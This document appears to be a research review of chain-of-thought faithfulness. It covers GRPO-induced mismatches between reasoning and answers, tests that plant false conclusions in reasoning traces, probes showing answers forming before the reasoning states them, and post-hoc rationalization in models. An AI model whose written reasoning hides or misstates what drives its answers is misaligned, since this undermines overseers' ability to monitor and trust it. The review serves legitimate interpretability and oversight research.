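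| Test | Consistency before GRPO | Consistency after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| MMVU (expert-level video questions) | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| SEED-Bench-R1 (next step in a video) | not reported | 57.9% |
| OS-Critic Bench (computer actions) | not reported | 90.5% |

The first two rows show that most of the mismatches were there before GRPO. After it, the mismatch rate rose from 14.8% to 18.7% on MathVista and from 17.7% to 20.3% on MMVU. Human experts who checked 50 responses per test also found fewer consistent ones after GRPO, down from 44 to 41 on MathVista and from 43 to 41 on MMVU, though differences this small could easily be chance. Accuracy on MMVU also fell slightly, from 61.3% to 60.8%, so the loss of consistency there didn't come with better answers.

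The judge's errors could matter when the changes are this small. In *VIDEOP2R* (2025), a study of another video model with the same fault, Claude 3.7 correctly extracted the answer implied by the reasoning in 96.5% of 400 responses. That 3.5% error rate is about as large as the changes Huang and colleagues report, although some errors should cancel out when the same judge reads both sets of responses.

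A second test by Huang and colleagues gave the opposite result. They kept each reasoning trace, shuffled the answer options and asked for the answer again. The model chose the same option only 5.9% to 31.4% of the time before GRPO, depending on the test, and 10.4% to 49.8% of the time afterward. The low rates probably come from traces that end with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", since the model may copy the letter even when C now stands for a different option. Copying the letter is one way of following the written reasoning, so this test doesn't quite measure consistency.

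The much worse figure on SEED-Bench-R1, 57.9%, was measured against a stricter standard. The judge, GPT-4.1, assessed whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer, so a response could fail for a thin argument even if its reasoning didn't contradict its answer. Some responses did contradict themselves. In one, the reasoning suggested moving a ball to the golf tee, but the answer was to hit it with the club.

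The KL penalty in standard GRPO, which discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behavior, also contributed to the mismatch between reasoning and answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and kept the outcome reward, consistency rose from 57.9% to 70.0%. They suspect that the penalty restrains reasoning more than answers because reasoning is longer. Training could then change the answer while the reasoning stayed close to the original model's. In a related setup, separate penalties for the reasoning and the answer raised consistency from 61.7% to 76.8%, which supports this explanation.

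The figure for computer actions works out to 70 mismatches in 738 judgments. Wu and colleagues classified the reasoning by counting words such as "valid" and "incorrect", and used a second model to break ties. This method may have misclassified the reasoning in some of the 70 cases.

### Which kind of mismatch does the reward encourage?

Huang and colleagues also sorted the MMVU responses of Video-R1-7B, which another team had trained with a variant of GRPO. The reasoning was correct but the answer was wrong in 18.4% of cases, and the reverse was true in 2.5%.

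The 18.4% is probably too high. The model answered 62.9% of the questions correctly, so these figures imply that its reasoning was right about 79% of the time. That would be higher than the 75.4% that Chen and colleagues list for GPT-4o's answers on MMVU, which is implausible for such a small model. Some of the reasoning that counted as correct presumably didn't lead to the right option.

The reward also doesn't easily explain why the more common mismatch was a wrong answer after sound reasoning. GRPO rewards the right label and penalizes the wrong one regardless of the reasoning, so training should make this mismatch rarer and lucky answers after faulty reasoning more common. The model may have learned to pick options from superficial cues, such as their position, and kept using those cues on new questions where they failed.

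Huang and colleagues suggest that penalizing sound reasoning also favors shorter, more hedged traces, but they didn't test this. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports evidence that training can favor longer traces instead. An outcome reward moved the text model Qwen3-8B toward its THINK mode, in which it writes out long reasoning. The responses most like that mode tended to get higher advantages, so training favored the style even though the reward depended only on the answer.

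### The case that outcome rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average. Let *s* be the share of traces with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning is followed by the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning is. The mean reward is then

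μ = *s*α + (1 − *s*)β.

If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (α − μ) ÷ σ = (1 − *s*)(α − β) ÷ σ

incorrect reasoning: (β − μ) ÷ σ = −*s*(α − β) ÷ σ.

When α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for correct reasoning and negative for incorrect reasoning, so training makes correct reasoning more common. For example, suppose 40% of traces are correct, and the right answer follows 90% of correct traces (α = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (β = 0.3). The mean reward is then 0.54, and the average advantages are +0.72 and −0.48.

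The proof assumes that α is greater than β, a condition Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. It also assumes that each group contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough to give stable averages. The four responses to the fertilizer puzzle violate the first assumption because half the sound traces and half the faulty ones got the right label, so the credit for reasoning canceled out.

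The theorem doesn't imply that answers will follow the reasoning. In the numerical example, a sound trace with a wrong label still gets −1.08, and a faulty trace with a right label gets +0.92. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training continues, but the reward pushes it up, because a right label is rewarded more than a wrong one even after faulty reasoning.

The effect is also weaker when answers are easy to guess. If β were 0.6 in the example, the average advantage of correct reasoning would drop from 0.72 to 0.40. This may be one reason models trained on multiple-choice questions about videos have more trouble than models trained on mathematics problems, whose answers are hard to guess.

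Wen and colleagues tested a larger, text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, on mathematics problems. They compared the base model with a version that another team had trained with a GRPO-style method. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each trace several times, and the researchers reviewed its verdicts on some of the hardest problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *K* attempts had both a right answer and correct reasoning.

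By this measure, the trained model did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at every *K* up to 1,024. When only the answers counted, the base model caught up given enough attempts, often by reaching the right answer through flawed reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two other problem sets and absent on a third, which contains many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. But even when the model got nearly all the easier training problems right, a substantial fraction of its right answers came with flawed reasoning.

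If a response has complete, correct reasoning and the right answer, the two must match. An increase in such responses is therefore evidence against the view that outcome rewards generally separate answers from reasoning, even though consistency was not measured.

### When the theorem's assumption fails

The theorem predicts little pressure on the reasoning when a model can answer equally well without it, because α and β are then nearly equal. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this prediction in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained the text model Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzles and other tasks, and measured two properties of its reasoning.

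The first measure was how much the probability of the answer changed when they cut the reasoning short. The second was whether GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer from the reasoning alone, with any explicit answer removed, as it did when it also had the question. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. On a matrix manipulation task, for instance, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

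On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as one trained with it. Where at least one measure was high, the model trained with reasoning did 18 percentage points better. Neither measure tracks how often the reasoning agrees with the answer, since a vague plan doesn't contradict the answer. But the results show that an outcome reward can improve answers without improving the reasoning meant to explain them.

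The assumption can fail more badly if a training question has a wrong official answer. Training then penalizes a model that reasons soundly, unless its final answer contradicts that reasoning. A video by Claudius Papirus, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, describes an apparent example from Anthropic. On a mathematics problem with a wrong official answer in training, Claude repeatedly computed 24 and then wrote 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing".

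This is a second-hand account of a single problem, but it suggests that training can also produce the mismatch in a leading text model. No one appears to have published consistency rates for a text-only model of that size before and after reinforcement learning.

### Does instruction tuning teach models to hedge?

In instruction tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies. If many of these end in "Unknown", the model will tend to write "Unknown" in similar situations. To look for this effect, Ling and colleagues gave their true-or-false logic questions to four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, comparing each base model with its instruction-tuned version.

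At the two smaller sizes, E2B and E4B, the tuned versions were more accurate but hedged more. On the FLD puzzles, each percentage point of extra accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra hedging. At the two larger sizes, 26B-A4B and 31B, tuning still improved accuracy but added almost no hedging.

This ratio, which Ling and colleagues call an "abstention tax", doesn't show that the hedging did any harm. Suppose a base model gets 40 out of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and hedges on 10. The tuned version gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and hedges on 20. The ratio is 1, yet the tuned version gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the extra hedges could have replaced mistakes.

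The gap also closed from both sides as the models got larger, with the tuned versions hedging less and the base models hedging more. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the only source of hedging. Tuning's effect at small sizes may also look larger than it is, because a small base model may rarely choose "Unknown" if it is bad at following instructions about which answers are available.

Ling and colleagues trace the extra hedging to an ambiguity in the training data. One example reply may end in "Unknown" because the facts don't settle the question, and another because the question was too hard. The two look the same, so the model learns from both in the same way. Later training on ratings of model responses could add to the problem if the raters can't see the reasoning and treat every hedge as safe. The model may learn that "Unknown" is an acceptable answer to any difficult question that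 offers it as an option.

This is plausible, but Ling and colleagues didn't examine the training data or train a model on data that kept the two kinds of hedge apart. The closest test is probably by Juran and colleagues, whose small model hedged far too much after training only on long proofs. That result shows that the choice of training examples can change how often a model hedges, but not that ambiguous hedges cause excessive hedging.

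The explanation also fits excess hedging better than it fits mismatches. If a training example contains a failed proof followed by "Unknown", its label agrees with its reasoning, so a model that imitates it will be consistent. To reach a definite conclusion and then hedge, the model would have to base its label on how hard the question looks instead of on what it has just written.

### Does right-or-wrong grading teach models to guess?

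Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training instead teaches models to guess, because right-or-wrong grading gives a hedge no more credit than a mistake.

GRPO can separate a model's answer from its reasoning. Suppose a model can't solve a true-or-false question, and its four responses are "True", "False", "Unknown" and "Unknown". One of the two guesses must be right. That guess gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three responses get −0.58 each. The two guesses therefore average +0.58, while the "Unknown" responses average −0.58. Over many such questions, training would make the model stop answering "Unknown".

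Some evidence fits this argument. Ling and colleagues cite a finding from AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, that performance dropped 24% after training for reasoning. In their own experiment on Olmo, offering "UNKNOWN" as an answer had the least effect on the version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

However, the same grading can encourage hedging if "Unknown" is sometimes the correct label. For example, a set of logic questions might be one-third true, one-third false and one-third undetermined. If a model finds proofs for 60% of the true and false questions and none for the undetermined ones, then about 56% of the questions left without a proof are undetermined, 22% are true and 22% are false. On those questions, answering "Unknown" earns an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.22 for guessing true or false.

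A model trained this way would learn to hedge whenever it failed to find a proof, even though 44% of those questions had a definite answer. If the training set contained no undetermined questions, it would learn to guess instead. Right-or-wrong grading could contribute to both errors, depending on how often "Unknown" was correct in training. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on sets with different shares of undetermined questions.

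## Does the final answer depend on the written reasoning?

The final answer often depends on the written reasoning, though not always on its last line. When researchers give a model a wrong line of reasoning, it often gives the wrong answer, even to questions it can get right without reasoning. Larger models are less likely to follow a false conclusion added to otherwise unchanged reasoning. On easy questions, researchers can often predict the answer from the model's internal numbers before it has written much of its reasoning.

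### Changing the reasoning

To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, researchers keep the question *x*, replace the trace *c* with an edited version *c*′ and have the model answer again. If p(*y* | *x*, *c*′) differs from p(*y* | *x*, *c*), the answer depends on what they changed. In the fertilizer puzzle, they might change "*r* holds in every case" to "*r* is open" and check whether the label changes from "True" to "Uncertain".

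An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the trace, or it may have used the rest of the trace and rejected the edited line because it doesn't follow.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut its reasoning short after each sentence, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The model was no more accurate with rows of dots in place of the reasoning than with no reasoning, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps.

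### Replacing a draft's conclusion

Xiong and colleagues adapted the test to reasoning models. They added a wrong conclusion to the end of finished drafts and had six open models write the answer stage. Some additions simply stated a wrong option after the words "But after considering all this, I think". GPT-4o-mini wrote the others, which argued briefly for the wrong option. The test used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 88 questions about global facts from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

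The researchers measured two things. Let *T*′ be the edited draft, *G* the explanation a model may write between the draft and its answer, and *M* the answer it gives. Draft reliance means that the answer stays the same when the model has to skip the explanation (∅):

*M*(*x*, *T*′, *G*) = *M*(*x*, *T*′, ∅).

Draft-answer consistency means that the answer matches the conclusion stated in the edited draft, written ANS(*T*′):

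*M*(*x*, *T*′) = ANS(*T*′).

The table gives the consistency rates for three models built on the same base model. R1-Distill-32B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, OR1 is R1-Distill-32B after further training with reinforcement learning, and QwQ was trained separately with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Model | Assertion | Argument | Assertion, no explanation | Argument, no explanation | Average |
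|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | R1-Distill-32B | 17.4% | 42.8% | 40.5% | 62.6% | 40.8% |
| GPQA | OR1 | 14.5% | 28.1% | 23.6% | 53.6% | 29.9% |
| GPQA | QwQ | 17.3% | 21.5% | 11.7% | 27.7% | 19.5% |
| MMLU | R1-Distill-32B | 74.1% | 90.3% | 70.7% | 92.0% | 81.8% |
| MMLU | OR1 | 41.9% | 58.7% | 37.5% | 60.4% | 49.6% |
| MMLU | QwQ | 9.8% | 12.1% | 12.7% | 19.0% | 13.4% |

These drafts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. When the three models continued their own drafts, the averages differed by about 7 points at most.

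The averages include responses in which the researchers prevented the model from writing an explanation, which isn't how people normally use these models. When R1-Distill-32B could write one, it followed the planted conclusion on GPQA only about 30% of the time.

On GPQA, the explanation changed the answer in 29% to 33% of cases for four of the six models, in 16% for QwQ, and in 51% for the smallest model. The answer stage therefore does more than summarize the draft, at least when the draft ends with a conclusion that doesn't fit the rest of it.

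"Draft reliance" is a slightly misleading name, because a model that ignored the draft and answered from the question both times would score 100%. QwQ had the highest draft reliance on GPQA, at 84%, but was the least likely to adopt the planted conclusion.

In one example, QwQ had to estimate a percentage for people in Tunisia as of 2018. The draft ended, "The final answer should be B" (39%). QwQ chose B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain first, it wrote that "39% or higher" was inconsistent with the data for Tunisia and chose A (24%). That reply contradicts the end of the draft without acknowledging it. But QwQ was probably right to reject B, because the draft's last sentence has the same wording as the assertions the researchers planted, which always named a wrong option.

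### Is it a mistake to ignore a false conclusion?

A model that ignores a planted false conclusion may be reasoning well, because the original reasoning is still in the draft, usually with its own conclusion, and contradicts the planted sentence. A model that always reported the conclusion supported by the original reasoning would score 100% on unedited drafts and 0% in this experiment. So QwQ's average of 19.5% doesn't mean that its answers normally contradict its drafts 80% of the time, and the natural mismatch rates reported earlier are far lower.

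Xiong and colleagues accept that the end of a draft can be worth ignoring, but they still count an answer that ignores it as unfaithful, because someone who monitors or edits the draft needs the answer to follow it. This is a reasonable concern about control, but a model that accepted any sentence inserted into its draft would reason worse, even though it would be easier to control.

The same problem affects their finding about reinforcement learning. OR1 was less consistent than R1-Distill-32B on both tests, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened hidden computation in the answer stage. The training could also have made the model better at recognizing bad conclusions. The drop on MMLU was about 32 points for both assertions and arguments, but the arguments also supported wrong options, so OR1 could have recognized those as bad too. The paper doesn't report how often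 the models gave the correct answer when they rejected the planted one, which would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also involves only one pair of models.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li et al., 2024) looked more closely at how models recover from planted errors. The researchers changed a number in correct solutions to arithmetic problems, had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue from there, and reviewed the results manually. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 also recovered more often from a miscopied number, which it could check against the earlier text, than from a miscalculated one. These differences suggest that the models were using the surrounding text, even though their answers didn't follow the error.

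Yee and colleagues count a recovery as faithful if the model points out the error, and as unfaithful if it silently continues with the right value. By that standard, the problem with QwQ's Tunisia reply is that it didn't mention the draft's conclusion. When errors were larger, GPT-4 recovered openly more often. Claude and Llama also recovered more often, but most of their extra recoveries were silent.

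A model may also reach the right answer after a wrong draft by solving the problem again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by removing the question, leaving the model with only the corrupted reasoning. Some models, especially larger ones, still reached the right answer. They must have recovered it from the reasoning, so an answer can depend on the written reasoning and still contradict its conclusion.

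When models reject text planted in their reasoning, it is probably not because they recognize the tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that reasoning models had only a slight ability to detect such edits, and did about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own.

### When the wrong conclusion is the only one

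Models are much more likely to follow a wrong conclusion if nothing else in the trace contradicts it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes ten problems that a model answered correctly without reasoning. When the researchers gave the model a complete trace that led to a wrong answer for each problem, it repeated the wrong answer on all ten. Ten problems is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain unless the answer depended on the trace.

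*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports a larger-scale experiment on questions about supplied documents, in which the researchers replaced the correct answer in a reasoning trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Across four sizes of Qwen3, this turned 39.9% to 63.6% of correct answers into wrong ones, even though the evidence was still in the prompt. For two of the models, accuracy with only the last line of the trace was at most 2 points lower than with the whole trace.

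*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar effect in three reasoning models. Hints inserted into their written reasoning reliably changed their answers across 45,000 samples.

A last line that states the answer can influence the model so much that it distorts the test. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct solutions to school mathematics problems and introduced errors into the last third. For Qwen2.5-3B, this lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with such a line, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed it. A researcher who didn't check for the effect of that line might conclude that the final steps were the most important part of the reasoning, when the model was mostly copying the answer.

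Garcia also kept all the correct steps and changed only the stated answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. The rate was 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger models evidently checked the stated answer against the steps or solved the problem again. This supports the view that larger models often reject a planted conclusion for good reasons, although the solutions were short and the problems were easy.

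An edit to the reasoning can also fail to change what a model does because it comes after the plan is written. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers changed a file's status from locked to unlocked, or the reverse, in an agent's finished reasoning. This almost never affected whether the agent moved the file, because the reasoning still contained the plan based on the original status. One edited trace listed a file as "unlocked" and then concluded that a different file was the only unlocked one. The paper points out that such an edit tests how the agent uses a finished plan, not how it arrived at the plan.

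No one appears to have run this kind of test on hedged labels. Researchers could take traces that end in "so *r* holds", change the conclusion to "so *r* is open" throughout, and compare the labels. If a model answered "Uncertain" in both cases, its hedge wouldn't depend on the written conclusion.

### Does the answer form before the reasoning states it?

If a model settles on an answer early, much of its later reasoning may have no effect on that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) tested for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes (small classifiers) to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through its reasoning. They then compared the probes' predictions with those of another model that read only the text so far.

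On MMLU, the probes predicted the answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer from beginning to end. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

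On the harder GPQA questions, by contrast, the probes started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at about the same rate as the model reading the text. The answers to these questions seem to have formed largely during the written reasoning.

A confident prediction from the probe doesn't prove that the answer is fixed. On a question about Python code, the probe was about 90% confident in an answer that would be right for Python 2. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. On an easy question, the first answer may stay the same only because the model finds no reason to change it.

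In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence of early decisions. They could sometimes predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine, before it wrote any reasoning. Shifting the model's internal numbers in the direction associated with the decision reversed its behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new choice. However, the shift also changed the reasoning, so the early signal could still have affected the choice through the reasoning.

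Garcia found less evidence of early answers. In tests run while models generated their solutions, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early. Together with the GPQA result, this suggests that early answers are common when a model can answer from memory and rarer when it has to calculate.

### Measuring commitment step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the timing at every step in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven tests. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and they treated a probability above 0.3 as a sign that the model had committed to that answer. A program then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far.

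The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was the "confabulated step", where the probability barely changes from one step to the next. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after its answer is already fixed.

The 58.0% doesn't mean that the answer came first in most traces. A step counts as confabulated if the two measures disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02. This could include steps where the probability stays near zero after the text has mentioned the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the answer usually appeared in the text before the lens detected it. The probability averaged 0.85 in a subset of 1,704 confabulated steps, which fits the researchers' interpretation, but the full collection has more than 100,000.

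In 2,123 of 12,004 responses, or about 18%, the lens clearly detected the correct answer at least two steps before it appeared in the text. Li and colleagues report that the rate was highest for R1-Distill-32B, at 44%.

These figures depend on what the lens detects. It tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one. It can also miss an answer the model has effectively worked out. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived that a quantity was at least 16, but the lens put the probability of "16" at zero. The probability jumped to 1 only at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect the answer's wording rather than whether the model has solved the problem.

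### Which parts of a trace can be removed?

Li and colleagues also tested whether the confabulated steps affected the answer. They stopped the reasoning at one of these steps and made the model answer, then did the same at a nearby step. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher at the confabulated step. The difference varied by task:

| Test | Accuracy at a confabulated step, compared with a nearby step |
|---|---|
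| ProsQA (planning) | +10.3 points |
| Logical deduction | +8.0 points |
| Tracking shuffled objects | +7.7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | +4.5 points |
| MATH-500 | −0.3 points |
| GPQA | −0.6 points |
| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | −4.5 points |

The last three differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the text after a model appears to commit to an answer is mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, but may still contain useful work on mathematics and science questions.

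A second experiment kept the trace at full length but replaced one step with text from a different problem. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The confabulated steps therefore mattered less, but most single steps in these traces had little effect on accuracy. Models can often work around one damaged step, especially if the same information appears elsewhere.

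Removing all the reasoning had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues also tested five models without reasoning, and their average accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 68.6% with reasoning. On ProsQA, accuracy was near zero without reasoning and above 94% with it. Yet in one ProsQA response, the lens suggested that R1-Distill-32B had settled on the answer at the first step, more than 30 steps before the end. If models had the answer that early, they should have been able to give it without much reasoning. The lens probably overstated how settled the answer was, unless the direct answers failed for another reason, such as their format.

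### Keeping the answer and disturbing the reasoning

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called MATCHA, in which the model gives its answer first and then explains it. The researchers make small changes to the question, chosen to disrupt the explanation while preserving the answer. They count a change as successful if the answer stays correct but the explanation becomes wrong.

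One question asked how many balloons there are in total if Joan has nine, Sally has five and Jessica has two. The researchers inserted stray words and fragments, including "amps-bal". DeepSeek-R1-7B still answered 16, but in its explanation it counted "Amps-bal" as another person with two balloons and got 18. It then noted that this total didn't match its answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and one of commonsense questions. Inserting text led the models to give a correct answer with a wrong explanation on 3.7% to 13.7% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, depending on the model. Changing a model's internal representation of the question, without changing the wording of the question, had the same effect on 5.8% to 15.2% of them.

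The inserted text changed the answer itself much more often, in roughly 30% to 50% of cases. Much of the effect seems to come from adding stray text of any kind. On one set of mathematics problems, random insertions succeeded against Llama-3-8B 10.0% of the time, and optimized ones 14.7%.

Jiang and colleagues present these results as evidence for their "decoupling hypothesis", that a model's reasoning and answer are only loosely connected. But in their format the model answers before it explains, so the answer can't depend on the explanation. They chose this order because when the reasoning comes first, damage to it often spreads to the answer. MATCHA therefore shows that a model can give a right answer and then justify it badly, but it doesn't test whether an answer depends on reasoning that comes before it.

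## Does a mismatch show that chain-of-thought is unfaithful?

A mismatch shows that something other than the written conclusion determined the label in that response, but not that the reasoning was fake. The cause could be chance in sampling the label, a tendency learned in training, or a choice the model had effectively made before it began writing. Agreement is also only weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because a model can write a fitting argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

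### Three explanations for one mismatch

Suppose a model works through the fertilizer puzzle, writes that *r* holds in every case, and answers "Uncertain". The model may have solved the puzzle through its written steps and made a mistake only in choosing the label. It may also have used those steps but had a preference for "Uncertain", learned in training, that outweighed them. Or it may have chosen "Uncertain" from the question alone, so that the written steps had no effect on the answer.

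One response can't tell these apart. Experiments could, if researchers kept the trace fixed and had the model produce only the label:

| Experiment | Slip | Habit | Idle trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the label again | Mostly "True" | Mostly "Uncertain" | Mostly "Uncertain" |
| Rewrite the trace to show that *r* is false | Mostly "False" | Mostly "Uncertain" | Mostly "Uncertain" |
| Remove "Uncertain" from the options | "True" | "True" | Same answer as with no trace |
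| Rewrite the trace and remove the option | "False" | "False" | Same answer as with no trace |

Resampling can't show whether a mismatch comes from a habit or from the model ignoring its trace. Removing the option may not show this either, since a model that ignores its trace could still answer "True" from memory. The combination in the last row is the best test, because only a model that uses its trace should switch to "False".

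Real results would be harder to interpret. A quirk of wording in one trace could make a model repeat the same mistake every time it reads that trace, so researchers would need to test many puzzles to distinguish this from a general tendency.

The published reruns don't settle the question, because the models wrote new reasoning each time. Rao and colleagues suggest that Claude gave wrong labels in the Novel Operator Test because it falls back on "False" when uncertainty builds up over a long chain, which would be a habit. But if Claude wrote its label before the steps, they can't have affected it.

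*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* offers better evidence of an override, because the researchers applied the pressure themselves and so know what made the model change its answer. When Qwen3-32B first gave in, its trace still supported the correct answer in 50% to 55% of cases, depending on the questions. With thinking turned off, the figure was 13% to 15%, and the model gave in more often. The paper concludes that separate reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. However, part of the difference may be automatic, since a model with thinking off has no separate text in which the right answer could still appear.

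A model can be influenced by a reasoning trace it doesn't need, so removing the trace can fail to reveal its influence. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. But on a test about anachronisms, where reasoning improved accuracy least, substituting a wrong trace changed more than half of each model's answers.

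### Answering "yes" both times

High consistency rates can't show that a model uses its reasoning. Suppose a model ignores its traces, the traces and the labels are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They would still agree about 90% of the time. If the same false beliefs caused both kinds of error, the traces and labels would agree even more often.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration that a plausible chain of thought can leave out the cause of an answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations argued for the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern.

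In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behavior without planting anything in the prompt. They asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Their 4,834 pairs covered 29 kinds of fact, such as the lengths of books and the latitudes of towns. They favored obscure items and removed pairs where the same answer to both questions could make sense. Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times.

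Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, tended to answer "yes" both when asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves* and when asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer. It consistently put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages, but it gave *The Great Hunt* over 800 pages in seven of ten responses to the first question and about 600 in all ten responses to the second. A response that compares 800 pages with 700 and answers "yes" would pass a check for consistency between its reasoning and its answer.

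The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned at least 5 points towards "yes" or "no", when half of each would have been correct.
- It did worse on the question where the lean favored the wrong answer.

A model could therefore meet the first condition by answering one question correctly every time and the other only half the time. The table gives the results for eight of the models, all from 2025 or earlier:

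| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Unfaithful pairs when "N/A" was allowed | Share of unfaithful pairs with "answer flipping" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.81% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 4.76% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.03% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 2.01% | 93.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0.06% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | not tested | 7.7% |
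| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | not tested | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% | not tested | 0% |

These are shares of question pairs, so they aren't comparable with mismatch rates, which are shares of responses.

The last column shows the share of unfaithful pairs with "answer flipping", where the model reasons the same way about both questions but fails to reverse its "yes" or "no", so at least one answer contradicts its reasoning. In one response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed Newport County on Rhode Island's eastern coast and Belknap County west of that coast, then answered that Belknap is not west of Newport. This complicates the usual reading of the experiment, because many of the pairs counted as unfaithful seem to contain ordinary mismatches, including nearly all of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. These shares are rough because the patterns overlap and the models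 that sorted them agreed only moderately.

Many pairs do fit the *Great Hunt* pattern. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts but not its argument in a median of 52% of pairs. In another 18%, it kept its facts and changed its argument. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" both when asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina and when asked the reverse. It compared their latitudes for the first question, but for the second it often reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

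### Where the lean comes from

Arcuschin and colleagues think that models often lean towards "yes" or "no" on a type of question and then write reasoning to support it. They acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer. In that case the trace could accurately show how the model reached its answer, even though its recall was bad.

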